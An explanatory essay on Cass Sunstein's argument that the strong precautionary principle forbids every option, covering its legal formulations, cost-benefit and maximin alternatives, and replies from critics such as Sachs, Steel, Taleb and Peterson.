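# Cass Sunstein's critique of the strong precautionary principle

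## What is the strong precautionary principle?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with dangers that scientists do not yet fully understand. The rules share the idea that a lack of scientific certainty about a harm is no reason to leave it unregulated. German policymakers took up this idea in the mid-1970s under the name *Vorsorgeprinzip*. By the early 2000s, versions of it appeared in at least fourteen international documents and in the European Union's treaty provisions on the environment. The United States never adopted it as a general rule. John Graham, a US official, told a conference in January 2002 that his government considered a universal precautionary principle mythical.

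The strong precautionary principle requires a government to regulate whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Weaker versions allow a government to regulate before anyone has proved harm, taking the cost into account. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing, because regulating and not regulating both create risks.

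### The demand for proof

Companies that face regulation often ask for conclusive proof that their product does harm. Sunstein's law review article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) gives tobacco as an example. The early evidence against cigarettes was suggestive rather than conclusive, tobacco companies to some extent manipulated and misstated it, and the resulting doubt held back a serious public health movement. Sensible people act on the likelihood of an illness without waiting for certainty, but a rule of waiting for proof gave smokers no protection in those years. *The Precautionary Principle in the 20th Century* (Harremoës et al., 2002) collects similar cases, including asbestos and the petrol additive MTBE, in which governments responded too slowly to real risks.

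An early example of the reasoning behind the principle concerns pollution of the North Sea. According to OSPAR's *International Conferences on the Protection of the North Sea*, Germany's Council of Environmental Advisors had great difficulty obtaining empirical evidence of ecological damage there. But the council knew something about the quantities of heavy metals, PCBs and other persistent substances entering the water, and it reasoned that their chronic toxicity could cause long-term and perhaps irreversible harm. It concluded that a successful policy had to rest on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or precautionary principle. If damage is irreversible, a policy that waits for proof of it will come too late to prevent it.

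Some members of the public, like industry, demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 poll that Sunstein cites, nearly one in five Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until people were sure it was really a problem.

### From Rio to Seas at Risk

Three declarations from the 1990s show how much versions of the precautionary principle differ. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that when threatened damage is "serious or irreversible", they would not use gaps in the science as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against it. This rules out only scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, so a government that declines to act because the remedy is too expensive has not violated the principle.

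The Wingspread Statement came out of a three-day meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists in Wisconsin in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation that links science with the public interest, convened the meeting with partners. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text, which calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". The harm no longer has to be serious, and the wording no longer mentions cost. The participants added that whoever proposes the activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof.

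The burden of proof is the duty to produce convincing evidence, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about a new chemical usually is inconclusive, so who carries the burden often decides the case. SEHN complained that existing policy placed the burden on victims, who had the difficult task of showing that a particular product had injured them. Sunstein observes that the effect of shifting the burden to an activity's proponent depends on what exactly the proponent must show. The Wingspread Statement does not specify this. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, proposed a standard that hardly any technology could meet. He told a US Senate subcommittee in 2002 that where there is a risk of significant damage and scientists are uncertain about it, the activity should not go ahead until evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

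The Seas at Risk declaration is older and stricter than Wingspread, so versions of the principle did not steadily become stronger over time. A federation of non-governmental organisations sponsored the conference that produced it, which met in Copenhagen in October 1994 and drew participants from 17 European countries, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Copenhagen: Save-the-Seas Talks*. The declaration holds that if the worst case for an activity is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is sufficient to stop it. The worst imaginable outcome therefore triggers the rule, however unlikely it is, and the required response is always to stop the activity.

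The law professor Richard Stewart sorted such formulas into four types in 2002. A factory might, for example, discharge a solvent into a river when nobody knows whether the solvent does substantial harm.

- Non-preclusion: scientific uncertainty does not bar regulation. The regulator may limit the solvent and may also decide to leave it alone.
- Margin of safety: the regulator sets the limit below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects. If studies show no harm to fish below 10 units per litre, the limit might be 1.
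- Best available technology: the factory must install the best pollution controls there are, unless it can show that the solvent presents no appreciable risk.
- Prohibition: the factory must stop the discharge altogether, unless it can show that the solvent presents no appreciable risk.

Rio fits Stewart's non-preclusion category, while Seas at Risk fits prohibition. The margin of safety is well established in American law, even though Congress avoided the word "precautionary". The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety". Sunstein points out that one could extend Stewart's list indefinitely, since every regulatory tool has a precautionary version. For instance, a rule requiring companies to disclose uncertain risks would cover the labelling of genetically modified food.

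### The version Sunstein attacks

As Sunstein defines it, the strong precautionary principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible danger to health, safety, or the environment, "even if the supporting evidence is speculative" and however much the controls would cost. To avoid absurdity, he adds a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, because nobody thinks it is enough that "someone, somewhere" takes a risk seriously. Once a risk meets that threshold, there is something like a presumption in favour of stringent controls.

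None of the three declarations contains exactly this rule. Sunstein believes that it matches what many of the principle's most enthusiastic supporters mean, and that with fairly modest changes it matches many legal texts too. Wingspread comes close, but it also calls for an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action", in a sentence that Sunstein leaves out when he quotes the declaration. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) presents Wingspread as an example of the strong version, but his longer article a year later places it partway along a continuum, with several European formulas beyond it. The strong principle he attacks is therefore something of a composite, and his argument applies to an actual law only as far as that law resembles it.

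Sunstein's critique largely does not apply to the European Commission's policy, for example. In a communication of February 2000, the Commission called for a scientific evaluation of the danger first, measures in proportion to the chosen level of protection, and an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. Sunstein calls the document "generally quite sensible". One of his few complaints is about its statement that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations, since a very slight gain in health would not justify an enormous expense.

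Sunstein accepts the weak version as "unobjectionable and important". People buy smoke detectors and wear seat belts against hazards they will probably never face, and governments may reasonably take similar precautions. He considers the weak version a truism, but a useful one as long as private groups keep demanding unambiguous evidence of harm. Governments still have to match their response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk to the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls.

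In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein writes that it does not make "the slightest sense" to oppose government regulation as such, and he calls for far more aggressive steps against smoking and significant steps against global warming.

### Weighing costs, with and without probabilities

Sunstein prefers cost-benefit analysis for most problems, which means comparing all the expected gains and losses of a policy, usually in money, before choosing it. Putting a price on danger is awkward. For example, Sunstein supposes that avoiding a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is worth $50 to a person. If 100,000 people each pay $50, together they spend $5 million and can expect to prevent one death, so analysts would say that a "statistical life" is worth $5 million.

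The Clinton administration wanted to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. By the estimates that Sunstein reports, the stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save anywhere from 5 to 112 lives annually. If it saved 112 lives, each would cost about $1.8 million, and the deaths prevented would alone justify the limit. If it saved 5, each would cost about $40 million, and they would not. Comparing costs and benefits this way shows that the decision depends on which estimate is right, though it doesn't settle that question. Under the strong precautionary principle, the cost would not matter, and the possibility of 112 deaths a year would be reason enough to regulate.

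The people who met at Wingspread distrusted this method. SEHN recorded their view that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt. Analysts can count a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated as zero, while counting the product's expected profits in full. Sunstein concedes much of this. He writes that cost-benefit analysis, understood in a certain way, may neglect dangers that nobody can establish with certainty, and that sensible analysts count speculative harms too. He also calls it "quite preposterous" to make economic efficiency the only basis for regulation. Both sides agree that uncertain harms should count, but they disagree about what to do about them.

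Counting a possible harm in the ordinary way requires a probability. Since Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), economists have used "risk" for situations where one can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and "uncertainty", or "Knightian uncertainty", for those where one cannot. Under risk, an analyst can multiply the size of a loss by its probability. A 1 percent chance of losing $1,980 is an expected loss of $19.80, slightly less than a sure loss of $20. Sunstein notes that most people would still choose to lose the $20, which is why they buy insurance. Improbable disasters also count under this method. A 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths is equivalent to one expected death, and he thinks a danger of that kind deserves extremely serious attention and a lot of money.

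Under uncertainty, analysts cannot calculate expected harm because they cannot assign probabilities. They may be unable to give even a range for the probability, and sometimes they cannot say how large the harm would be. One rule that works without probabilities is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein, who called it "minimax" in 2003, granted that it is sometimes the best response, and in *Laws of Fear* he included it in an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potential catastrophes whose probability cannot be assigned. The boundary between risk and uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Giandomenico Majone, a critic of European precautionary policy, challenges the distinction itself, and Sunstein observes that research often turns uncertainty into risk over time, so gathering information can be far better than preparing for the worst case.

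### How the argument developed

Sunstein developed the book's argument in stages. He had already used the book's main title for a working paper, *The Laws of Fear* (2001). The first short statement of the case against precaution was *The Paralyzing Principle*, six pages in the winter 2002–2003 issue of *Regulation*, a magazine published by the libertarian Cato Institute. In it, Sunstein claimed that the principle forbids everything and gave a psychological account of why people fail to notice. He developed the same case over more than fifty pages in the 2003 *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* article, and acknowledged at the end that he had not suggested any particular substitute for the principle.

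Sunstein proposed a substitute for the strong precautionary principle in the Seeley Lectures, which he gave at Cambridge University in 2004 and turned into *Laws of Fear* the following year. He added to his criticism a qualified defence of cost-benefit analysis, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, and "libertarian paternalism", an approach developed with the economist Richard Thaler that steers people towards better choices without removing the others. He also discussed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which President George W. Bush had defended by arguing that a country which waits for threats to materialise fully has waited too long. Sunstein remarks that environmentalists reason in essentially the same way about pesticides and global warming.

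Writers before Sunstein had noticed that safety measures can themselves do harm. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). *Risk versus Risk* (1995), edited by John Graham and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, examined cases in which reducing one risk raises another. Indur Goklany's *The Precautionary Principle* (2001) stressed that a ban on the insecticide DDT could increase malaria in poor countries. Sunstein draws on all of them in his analysis but does not always accept their remedies. Wildavsky wanted to replace precaution with "resilience", trusting nature and society to absorb even strong shocks. Sunstein replies that many systems are not resilient, though some are, and that a general presumption of resilience can itself lead to deadly errors. Goklany proposed criteria for ranking dangers, such as putting immediate threats first.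 Sunstein doubts some of these criteria, since a distant threat may deserve priority if it is large enough.

The nearest forerunner of Sunstein's critique is Frank Cross's *Paradoxical Perils of the Precautionary Principle* (1996), which argued that precaution can have perverse effects. Sunstein finds much of it convincing but makes a different claim. Cross argues that the principle gives regulators bad guidance, which can leave people less safe. Sunstein argues that the strong principle gives no guidance because no available choice complies with it, and that regulators who believe they are following it are merely ignoring some of the risks. He still partly agrees with Cross, calling the principle as people actually apply it "crude and sometimes perverse".

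To show that a particular ban is perverse, Cross has to establish that it does more harm than good, whereas Sunstein only has to find a plausible danger on each side, which is far easier. But Sunstein's conclusion depends heavily on how little evidence the principle requires before a danger counts. If it required more, some dangers on one side or the other would no longer count, and the principle could begin to favour one course over another.

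## Why does Sunstein say the principle forbids every option, and is he right?

Sunstein's argument has three premises, and its conclusion follows if all of them are true.

1. A government must stringently control anything that poses a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment.
2. Regulating is a choice that can do harm, and so is leaving an activity alone. The rule therefore applies to both.
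3. In the cases that people argue about, every available choice poses a plausible risk.
4. The rule therefore forbids every choice.

Sunstein's argument fails in any case where one option is safe, so it depends largely on how often regulation creates dangers of its own. In 2003 he called such dangers "the rule, not the exception". In *Precautions & nature* (2008), he went further and wrote that the regulation the principle requires "always" creates risks, so that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

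### How regulation creates risk

Some regulations deprive people of things that would have kept them alive or healthy. Long testing before a drug goes on sale protects patients from dangerous drugs, but patients who need a good drug may die while they wait, a problem known as "drug lag". Sunstein calls benefits lost to regulation, such as these missed cures, "opportunity benefits". He gives genetically modified food as another example, since cheaper and healthier crops might save many lives in poor countries. Even a pollutant can have benefits. Ground-level ozone probably causes a range of illnesses and some deaths, but there is evidence that it reduces skin cancer and cataracts.

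Regulation can also create substitute risks by pushing people towards something else that is dangerous. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. When the EPA tried to ban most uses of asbestos, a federal court observed that many of the likely substitutes were also known to cause cancer.

A country could build solar plants instead of using nuclear power or coal. Sunstein considers this in a footnote and replies that the alternatives have problems of feasibility and expense. But expense is not a danger to health, safety or the environment, so the strong principle would seem to permit solar power. His argument therefore needs the more controversial claim that spending a lot of money on regulation itself causes deaths.

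The idea is that expensive rules make people poorer, and poverty is bad for health. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7.25 million spent and one for every $15 million. Another study found that regulation affects mortality twice as much when its costs fall on the poorest fifth of the population as when they fall on the richest fifth. Other economists thought such deaths were possible but unlikely. Sunstein endorses neither figure and does not say that anyone has clearly demonstrated the link, only that reasonable people believe in it. That is enough for the strong principle to apply, because a risk only has to be plausible.

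### The arsenic limit

The stricter arsenic limit for American drinking water shows how this works. At one death per $7.25 million, spending $200 million a year on it costs about 28 lives, and at one per $15 million it costs about 13. Subtracting these from the 5 to 112 lives that the limit might save gives four possible results:

| Lives the limit saves each year | Net result at one death per $15 million | Net result at one death per $7.25 million |
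|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 more deaths | 23 more deaths |
| 112 | 99 fewer deaths | 84 fewer deaths |

Keeping the old limit might kill 112 people a year, and adopting the new one might kill 13 or 28, depending on the estimate. Both risks are plausible, so the strong principle forbids both limits, even though the risks differ in size. The new limit does more good than harm on either estimate if it saves more than 28 lives a year, and more harm than good if it saves fewer than 13. An official could use these figures to choose a limit, or at least to decide what further research would be worthwhile. Under the strong principle the figures make no difference, because only the existence of a risk counts.

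Removing arsenic could also create a substitute risk. Christine Todd Whitman, then head of the EPA, said in 2001 that the cost of removal had already forced some water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with even worse water. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, doubts that regulators could work out how many people would switch to wells, how polluted the wells would be, or how many users would fall ill. He warns that opponents of regulation can use such side effects as a scare tactic. Counting only the harmful side effects also underestimates what a regulation achieves, because regulation can have good ones too. Measures that cut carbon dioxide, for example, often cut sulphur dioxide as well.

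### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Sunstein thinks the strong principle forbids every option, and that many people still find it useful because they notice only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains (loss aversion), so they worry more about the harm a new drug might do than about the cures they might miss. Many also believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. Hazards that come easily to mind seem larger (the availability heuristic); for example, air travel causes more public concern than heat waves do. People also tend to think about how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. When they look at one problem at a time, they miss the side effects of solving it.

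Sunstein thinks precaution is bound to be selective, because no society can be highly precautionary about every risk. For example, Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease.

Sunstein grants, however, that people are often short-sighted and too optimistic, and that the principle may help by drawing attention to dangers they would otherwise neglect. The legal scholar David Dana defends the principle on this ground, arguing that it corrects people's reluctance to accept a certain loss now to avoid an uncertain one later. Sunstein replies that there are often neglected interests on both sides, such as those of the poor people who might benefit from genetically modified crops.

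Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, explained public fears differently. They argued that people's cultural values shape their beliefs about what is dangerous, a process they call cultural cognition. Someone who distrusts big business, for example, might be quicker to believe that nuclear power is unsafe. The dispute had political consequences because Sunstein wanted to give experts more authority over risk. The Cultural Cognition Project (2016), Kahan's research group, later described Sunstein's remedy as moving as much of this power as possible to politically insulated agencies. If people's fears express their values, a government that overrules the fears also overrules the values. *Fear of Democracy* concedes that this may be the best reason to adopt Sunstein's programme, since expert analysis could keep a divisive contest between cultural visions out of the law.

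Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality (the limits of human reasoning), not an alternative to it. For example, people take many of their beliefs about risk from those around them, so different groups come to fear different things. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular perceptions of risk in this way.

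The logic of the paralysis argument doesn't depend on either side's account of psychology. If a ban on nuclear power would lead to more deaths from coal, it would do so no matter why people overlook those deaths. But Kahan and his co-authors do weaken Sunstein's suggestion that selective precaution is simply a mistake, because a community might know about both dangers and care more about preventing one of them.

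### Do regulations fall under the rule?

Sachs, a law professor at the University of Richmond, says that Sunstein attacks a caricature. Sachs defines the strong principle as a presumption in favour of regulating activities and products that pose serious threats to health or the environment. Whoever proposes the activity or product has to overcome that presumption, but does not have to prove that there is no risk at all. Legislators decide how much risk is acceptable and what a company must show. Sachs also points out that Sunstein conceded the strongest version might be "a position that no one is ultimately willing to hold".

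Under this definition, the principle applies to a new pesticide but not to a law against it. The burden falls only on the pesticide, so the contradiction disappears. Sachs compares this with the licensing of doctors. Licensing keeps untrained people from performing surgery, but it also limits the number of doctors, and 65 million Americans live in areas short of health professionals. Lives are at stake either way, yet all fifty states require a licence, and few people would say that abolishing the requirement would be just as precautionary.

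The example shows that a precautionary rule can give clear instructions, but not why deaths caused by regulation should count for less. Some philosophers have argued that they should because the duty not to do harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that this argument supports the opposite conclusion. A government acts when it regulates, so any harm the regulation does would breach the stronger duty, while the reason for regulating would be the weaker duty to protect people.

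Sachs's more practical answer is that legislators can deal with harmful side effects when they write the law. The US Food and Drug Administration has faster procedures for important new drugs. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 banned DDT worldwide but let countries register to keep using it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria. These sensible arrangements show that precautionary laws can take their own harmful effects into account. They do not refute Sunstein, though, because the negotiators arrived at the DDT exception by considering the risks on both sides, as he recommends.

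### Thresholds and consistency

Another way to avoid paralysis is to require better evidence before a risk counts. Steel argues that a fixed threshold is not enough, because the evidence that a precaution does harm may meet it too. Drug lag is an example, since there is good evidence both that some new drugs are dangerous and that delaying new drugs can lead to deaths.

Steel therefore adds a consistency requirement. Every version of the precautionary principle specifies how strong the evidence must be, how bad the harm must be and how the government should respond. These can vary from case to case, but the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution. If several precautions pass this test, the government should prefer the least costly one.

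Suppose any plausible risk of death is enough to justify action on arsenic. This version of the principle supports both adopting the stricter limit and rejecting it, because spending $200 million might also cause deaths, so it fails Steel's test. A version that required well-established evidence of harm might count the cancers that arsenic causes but not the disputed deaths from spending. It would then support the stricter limit without contradicting itself. In other cases, every version may fail. Steel gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a possible example, and says that if no version can consistently recommend the war, the precautionary principle cannot justify it.

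This removes the paralysis, because a principle can fail to justify a precaution without forbidding every option. But it gives a lot of discretion to whoever chooses the settings. Two officials could pick different standards of evidence, both consistent, and reach opposite conclusions about arsenic. Steel limits this discretion by requiring that the response match the severity and plausibility of the threat. He also rules out standards so demanding that scientific uncertainty becomes an excuse for doing nothing, but officials still have to judge how much evidence is enough.

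The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a much narrower rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). As Steel reports it, the rule recommends a precaution when the probabilities are entirely unknown, the precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe, it requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. The rule is coherent, because a precaution that meets these conditions poses no serious danger itself, but it is also very easy to accept. Sunstein objects that real environmental policy usually involves hard trade-offs, and Steel agrees that Gardiner's rule avoids the charge of incoherence but is open to the charge of triviality.

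### Restricting the principle to ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, keep a very strict rule but apply it only to harm that could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. For everything else they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Most of Sunstein's examples, including arsenic and drug testing, would therefore fall outside the principle.

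They give two reasons for treating ruin differently. First, small risks of ruin add up. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk once will almost certainly survive, but after 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is about 63 percent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 percent. Second, ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

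On this basis, Taleb and colleagues would severely limit genetically modified crops, which they think could cause global harm, but not nuclear energy, whose dangers they consider more limited and better understood. Sunstein's reply that such crops might feed hungry people does not work against this version, because a famine, however terrible, would not end humanity. The argument depends on whether modified crops could cause ruin, which is a question for biologists.

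But the paralysis can return if both options carry a real chance of ruin. Suppose a technology might destroy humanity but might also prevent another catastrophe from doing so. Using it and forgoing it then both have infinite expected harm, so the calculation cannot rank them. Choosing between them would require comparing the two probabilities, but the infinite harms make that comparison irrelevant.

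### Peterson's theorem

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove mathematically that the principle is incoherent. His charge is different from Sunstein's. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) explains that Peterson shows the principle conflicts with other rules of rational choice, not that it contradicts itself.

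Peterson's most general version of the principle applies when two actions could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes and the risks are not negligible. If one action is sufficiently more likely to lead to such an outcome, the principle requires choosing the other. Peterson combines this with three conditions. Two are standard: a person's preferences must form a consistent ranking, and nobody should prefer an action that turns out no better than the alternative whatever happens. The third, which Peterson introduced, is that any change in the chances of ordinary outcomes can be balanced exactly by some change in the chance of a fatal one.

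Boyer-Kassem illustrates the balancing condition with a gamble that has four equally likely results: +10, +5, −5 and −10. If the chance of winning 10 falls from 25 to 15 percent and the chance of winning 5 rises to 35 percent, the gamble gets worse. Lowering the chance of losing 10 to 15 percent and raising the chance of losing 5 to 35 percent exactly offsets this. Peterson proved that no decision rule can satisfy all four of his requirements, and he concluded that, of the four, we should give up the precautionary principle.

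Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but rejects its assumptions. He argues that a believer in precaution has no reason to accept the balancing condition, since the point of the principle is that ordinary benefits cannot make up for a catastrophe. He also objects that Peterson assumes the possible outcomes are known, whereas some of the most important cases involve surprises, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer.

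His last objection is that Peterson's rule is based only on the most likely fatal outcome of each action. Suppose a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant can use one of two methods. The first has a 10 percent chance of killing the team, in one kind of accident. The second could kill them in five different ways, each with a 4 percent chance, for a total of 20 percent. Peterson's rule compares 10 percent with 4 percent, so it may recommend the second method, even though that method is twice as dangerous and no sensible advocate of precaution would choose it.

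Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintained that he could answer each objection, and Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by his objections. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, then showed that similar conflicts arise under much weaker assumptions, which do not require people to compare every pair of probabilities or to say how much one outcome is worth in terms of another. One of his results is that a rule treating two actions as equally acceptable whenever they are equally likely to cause a catastrophe conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, a lower chance of a bad outcome is better. The conflict arises because one of the two actions may have better ordinary results. Stewart grants that a defender of precaution might drop that part of the rule, but he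 also extends Peterson's other theorem, which does not rely on it.

These results are a problem for anyone who wants a precise precautionary decision rule, but they give little support to Sunstein's claim of paralysis. Peterson's rule takes into account the dangers of every action, including regulation, and still recommends one action over another if the first is sufficiently less likely to end in disaster.

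### Does an amended principle become ordinary balancing?

Sunstein anticipated that his critics would amend the principle. He accepted that this could remove the problem, but said the result would be "much less distinctive" and would increasingly resemble an effort to weigh benefits against costs. He is right about some amendments. An official who allows DDT where malaria is common has weighed one danger against another. But Sunstein's description doesn't fit the version that Taleb and his co-authors defend, which rules out weighing ruin against anything.

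Sunstein's objection also doesn't fit the kind of law that Sachs wants, even when that law includes a cost-benefit test. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", taking costs and benefits into account. Of the some 84,000 chemicals that came onto the market, the agency restricted five under that standard in thirty-five years. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, sets a date after which companies may no longer sell a substance "of very high concern". A manufacturer can get permission to continue by showing, among other things, that the benefits to society exceed the costs. Both laws involve weighing costs and benefits, but when the evidence is inconclusive, the chemical stays on sale under the American law and comes off the market under the European one.

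Sachs admits that placing the burden on companies has limits. Natural disasters and epidemics have no proponent who could bear it, and reviewing every risky product in advance would be expensive and might reduce competition. He would therefore reserve the approach for serious threats that lawsuits, insurance and later regulation cannot handle. Legislators would have to compare costs and benefits to decide which threats those are, as Sunstein would expect. But once they have decided, regulators can apply the resulting rule to individual cases without repeating the comparison. For example, a company that wants to store hazardous waste may not open the site until it shows that it meets the safety standards.

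## What does Sunstein propose instead, and does it escape his own objection?

In 2003 Sunstein had no replacement for the strong precautionary principle, and he had doubts about the most obvious candidate. A supporter could say that the principle is really maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case when probabilities are unknown. Sunstein found this plausible but saw three problems. The precautionary principle is a different rule, so people who mean maximin should say so and compare it with the alternatives. Assuming the worst also exaggerates the dangers that scientists understand least, so those dangers would take up too much of a regulator's limited budget. Finally, research can often supply the missing probabilities.

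Two years later, in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*, the fifth chapter of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators facing such risks, he wrote, "might well do best to follow maximin". Limiting the rule to catastrophes leaves regulators fewer dangers to overspend on, which reduces the budget problem but doesn't remove it. He also proposed special treatment for irreversible harm, and margins of safety for some lesser dangers. For most other problems he relied on cost-benefit analysis, with libertarian paternalism to steer people's private choices.

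### Cost-benefit analysis as the default

Cost-benefit analysis avoids the paralysis because it involves estimating how large each risk is. An analyst can find that one danger is ten times as large as the other and choose accordingly.

Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, distinguishes between treating the result of a cost-benefit analysis as binding, as a presumption that special circumstances can rebut, and as one consideration among several. He offers a "qualified defense" of the method. Without some sense of costs and benefits, he writes, regulators are "making a stab in the dark", but the analysis doesn't supply definite answers.

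The method requires prices for things that nobody sells. At the time, the EPA valued a life at about $6.1 million, based mostly on studies of how much extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs and how much consumers pay for safer products. It also valued a case of chronic bronchitis at $260,000, an emergency hospital visit for asthma at $9,000 and a lost day of work at $83.

Sunstein was reviewing *Priceless*, by Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, who thought this approach morally obtuse. Some studies found that non-unionised workers received little or nothing extra for facing danger, and that African-American workers received much less than white workers. Taken literally, the method would value these workers' lives less. Analysts also discounted future deaths as if they were money. At the standard rate of 7 percent a year, preventing 1,000 fatal cancers in 2025 counted the same as preventing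 260 in 2005.

Sunstein concedes that willingness to pay is sometimes the wrong measure. It depends on how much money people have, and what they buy as consumers may differ from what they would support, on reflection, as citizens. He therefore thinks that governments should protect poor people who would benefit from an environmental rule, even if they could pay little for it. He also concedes that the method doesn't work when analysts have no probabilities, and he uses maximin in those cases.

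### Catastrophe, irreversibility and margins of safety

Expected value may not be enough even when the probabilities are known. In Sunstein's example, people who prefer a sure loss of $20 to a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980 are paying a 20-cent premium for safety, and a society might reasonably pay a premium to avoid a catastrophe.

A person following maximin would also choose to lose the $20, because the gamble could lose them $1,980. But they would still choose the sure loss if it were $1,900, and hardly anyone would pay that much to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. Sunstein's case for maximin is strongest when a regulator can't assign probabilities, because otherwise the regulator can calculate the expected loss and add a premium for caution.

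For irreversible harm, Sunstein borrows the idea of an option from finance. A government gives up something now to keep the freedom to decide later. Suppose logging a forest would bring in $10 million. The forest's value as wilderness is either $18 million or nothing, with equal probability, and researchers will know which in a year. Preserving it forever is worth $9 million on average, so logging looks better. But by waiting a year, the government can keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and log it otherwise. Even if the delay reduces the timber's value to $9 million, waiting is worth $13.5 million on average, which is $3.5 million more than logging at once.

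This calculation needs probabilities too. Sunstein (2024) acknowledged in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that officials who lack the information to decide will probably be unable to calculate what waiting is worth. Waiting can also be deadly, as in a pandemic. And regulation can be irreversible, since a government can't recover the money it spent closing a power station. The option argument favours whichever choice is easier to undo, and sometimes that means not regulating yet.

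Sunstein proposes margins of safety for dangers that could not cause a catastrophe but still give special reason for concern. The width of a margin should depend partly on its cost. In 2003 he had already supported "prudent avoidance", or taking inexpensive steps against possible dangers as long as they don't cause a lot of public fear. He also wants governments to choose the cheapest measure that works. If replacing one chemical removes a danger as completely as closing the factory, the government should replace the chemical.

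### When maximin gives good advice

John Rawls, whose work Sunstein draws on, thought maximin made sense only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gaining more than the rule guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner built his core precautionary principle on these conditions. He illustrates them with a choice between an option that leads to either $100 or being shot and one that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the chooser doesn't know the probabilities, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

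Maximin does much worse when these conditions don't hold. The table below illustrates this with a government that must allow or restrict a new technology. Gains and losses are in millions of dollars. The figures in the last row are Sunstein's own, and the others are invented.

| Situation | Allow: goes well | Allow: goes badly | Restrict | Maximin chooses | Restricting has the higher expected value if the chance of a bad outcome is above |
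|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap precaution | +100 | −100,000 | +90 | Restrict | 0.01% |
| Ruinous precaution | +100 | −100,000 | −99,000 | Restrict | 99% |
| Huge gain forfeited | +2,000 | −10 | 0 | Restrict | 99.5% |

A government following maximin always restricts, because the rule compares only the worst outcomes. This is good advice when precaution is cheap, since the government gives up $10 million to avoid losing $100 billion. When precaution is ruinous, it accepts a certain loss of $99 billion to avoid a possible loss of $100 billion. In the last case, it gives up a possible $2 billion a year to avoid a possible loss of $10 million.

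Sunstein therefore wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by following maximin. He thinks they can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities, and he calls this a rough form of cost-benefit analysis. This approach explains why maximin is attractive in the first row and unattractive in the others. But most people who reject maximin in the last two rows probably also believe that disaster is less than 99 percent likely, which means they already know something about the probability. Without any such knowledge, the size of the gains and losses is not enough to show that maximin is mistaken.

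### Revisions from 2006 to 2024

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein developed separate precautionary principles for irreversible and for catastrophic harm. He also gave reasons for extra caution that apply even when probabilities are known. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophic event, and politicians tend to delay action when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. A 2007 article set out several versions of the catastrophe principle, some stricter than others.

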